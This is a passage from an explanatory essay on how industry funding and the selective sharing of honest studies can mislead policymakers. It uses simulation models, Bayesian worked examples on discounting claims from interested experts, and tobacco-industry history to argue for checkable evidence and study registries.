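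In the simulations, even modest funding from the company made the scientists less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding made matters worse. The funding had no such effect if all the scientists started with the same method. A public agency made the bias worse when it funded the most productive scientists, because the company had already made its favorites productive. The agency helped only if it ignored the trials the company had paid for.

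The model may exaggerate how long a field stays wrong, because its scientists never compare their methods. Real scientists eventually did, and several with industry funding helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. The model does provide an answer to the common defense that industry scientists have the same training and integrity as everyone else. That may well be true, but companies can still choose which of them to fund.

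### How honest studies can mislead

A company may not need to fund any research if it can choose which results people hear about. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) also models this strategy. In its model, scientists study a new treatment that works 55 percent of the time, while the old one works 50 percent. At first they know only that the new one is either slightly better or slightly worse. They test it, share their results and revise their beliefs. Policymakers do no research, start out doubtful about the new treatment and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist reads every study and sends the policymakers only those in which the new treatment happened to do worse than the old one.

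In many of the simulations, the scientists became more than 99 percent certain of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. This happened even though the scientists had done honest work and the propagandist had sent the policymakers only real studies.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose there are 20 studies of ten patients each, and 110 of the 200 patients recover, or 55 percent. In studies this small, about one in four will have fewer than five recoveries by chance, which makes the new treatment look worse than the old one. Suppose that five of the 20 do, with 18 recoveries among their 50 patients.

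A policymaker who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the new treatment is better can use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities, to revise that estimate as results come in. If the treatment works 55 percent of the time if it is better and 45 percent if it is not, each recovery multiplies the odds that it is better by 55/45, and each failure by 45/55.

| What the policymaker sees | Chance that the new treatment is better |
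|---|---|
| All 20 studies | 95% |
| Ten typical studies (55 recoveries among 100 patients) | 71% |
| The same ten, plus the propagandist's five | 13% |
| Only the propagandist's five | 2% |

The policymaker mistakenly treats the five studies as if the propagandist had not selected them. Someone who knew that these were the only unfavorable studies out of 20 would reach the opposite conclusion. If the new treatment worked only 45 percent of the time, about ten of the 20 should have been unfavorable, so finding only five suggests that it is better.

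Larger studies produce fewer misleading results for a propagandist to publicize. With 100 patients per study instead of ten, only about 13 percent would point the wrong way, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in 1,000 would. Weatherall and colleagues also found that policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists. But if policymakers still listened to the same number, adding scientists to the field often made them do worse, because the propagandist then had more misleading results to choose from. A company that does its own research can mislead most effectively by running many tiny studies and publishing only the favorable ones.

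Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. When a journalist in the model reported one study from each side in every round, the policymakers learned the truth more slowly than when the journalist picked two studies at random. Real press coverage of research on passive smoking often presented two sides. Kennedy and Bero (1999) found that 62 percent of 272 articles called the research controversial.

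These are simulations, so they show that selective sharing can work, but not how often it has. The simulated policymakers are also unusually trusting, since they never question why one source sends only bad news about the new treatment. A disaster that has never happened doesn't produce a stream of small studies to choose from, but a company that wants to dismiss the danger can still choose experts who sincerely think it is unlikely and promote them.

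### What a reassurance is worth

Bayes' rule can also show how far to discount a claim from someone with a vested interest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. A disinterested expert calls it safe in 90 percent of cases where it is safe and 20 percent of cases where it is dangerous. An expert who works for the manufacturer calls it safe in 98 percent of the safe cases and 80 percent of the dangerous ones.

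The chance of danger after the disinterested expert says "safe" is:

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 2.4 percent

It may be easier to picture 1,000 such technologies, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe.

| What the expert says | Dangerous cases | Safe cases | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert says "safe" | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Interested expert says "safe" | 80 | 882 | 8.3% |
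| Disinterested expert says "dangerous" | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Interested expert says "dangerous" | 20 | 18 | 53% |

If the manufacturer's expert says "safe", the chance that the technology is dangerous hardly changes, because he would probably have said so anyway. But if he admits that it is dangerous, the chance rises from 10 percent to about 53 percent, slightly more than if the disinterested expert had said it. How far to discount a claim depends on how often the person would make it if it were false, compared with how often they would make it if it were true.

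The same reasoning applies to people who gain from alarm. If a campaigner says "dangerous" in 98 percent of dangerous cases and 80 percent of safe ones, her warning raises the chance of danger only from 10 to about 12 percent. It can be hard to tell whether someone gains from alarm or from reassurance, as with AI executives who warn that AI could kill everyone.

Several experts with a vested interest may provide little more evidence than one. If ten of them gave independent opinions, and all said "safe", the chance of danger would fall to about 1.4 percent. But if the manufacturer picked the ten because it knew what they would say, the public would learn almost nothing from their agreement.

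Nobody knows these percentages exactly. Comparisons like those for tobacco reviews and drug trials can suggest whether the discount should be large or small, but only for questions that scientists have since settled.

### Why the source can't settle the question

People sometimes reject a claim outright, rather than discount it, because of who made it. This is a fallacy, because a claim can be true whatever the speaker's reasons for making it. In the example, the manufacturer's reassurance should still slightly lower our estimate of the chance of danger. It should raise that estimate only if the manufacturer is more likely to say "safe" when the technology is dangerous than when it is safe, as might happen if the company speaks up only after its own tests go badly.

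Officials who ignore criticism because of the critic's motives can miss valid objections. The tobacco industry criticized the statistics and choice of studies in the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1992 report, which classified secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer. Some of the criticisms were valid. According to Bero, the agency's revisions in response improved the report, although the volume of comments probably delayed its release.

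Researchers disagree about whether to give industry-funded work less weight at all. Some argue that scientists should judge facts regardless of who reports them, and one group of industry scientists called the suspicion of their work "completely irrational", as Holman and Bruner recount. They have a point about arguments, since a reader can check an argument for flaws. But when a reader has to take an expert's word for something, it matters whether the expert would have said the same thing if it were false.

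### Evidence that others can check

The source of a claim matters less when other people can check the evidence. Suppose the experts' opinions rest entirely on a test that anyone can repeat, and that 99 percent of safe technologies pass it but only 1 percent of dangerous ones do. Someone who repeats the test and sees the technology pass can lower their estimate of the chance of danger from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent. The experts' opinions then add no further evidence, regardless of who paid them.

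Checking can take a long time, however. In 1981 the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study that linked secondhand smoke to lung cancer. The tobacco industry argued that he had misclassified some smokers as nonsmokers, and secretly organized a study in Japan to support this. The industry's consultant, Peter Lee, published the results in 1995 as sole author. Eiji Yano, a Japanese scientist who had worked on the study, did not know that Lee had published it. But he had kept the original data, and in 2005 he showed that Lee had left some of it out and that the full data changed the conclusion. If the companies alone had kept the data, Lee's result might still stand.

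Checking studies one at a time isn't always enough. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, every study the propagandist shares would pass, because the scientists did them all properly. To find out what is missing, a reader needs a list of all the studies that researchers began, including unpublished ones. Medicine has registries of clinical trials for this purpose, but journals that publish research on technology companies' products don't usually require anything similar, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues.
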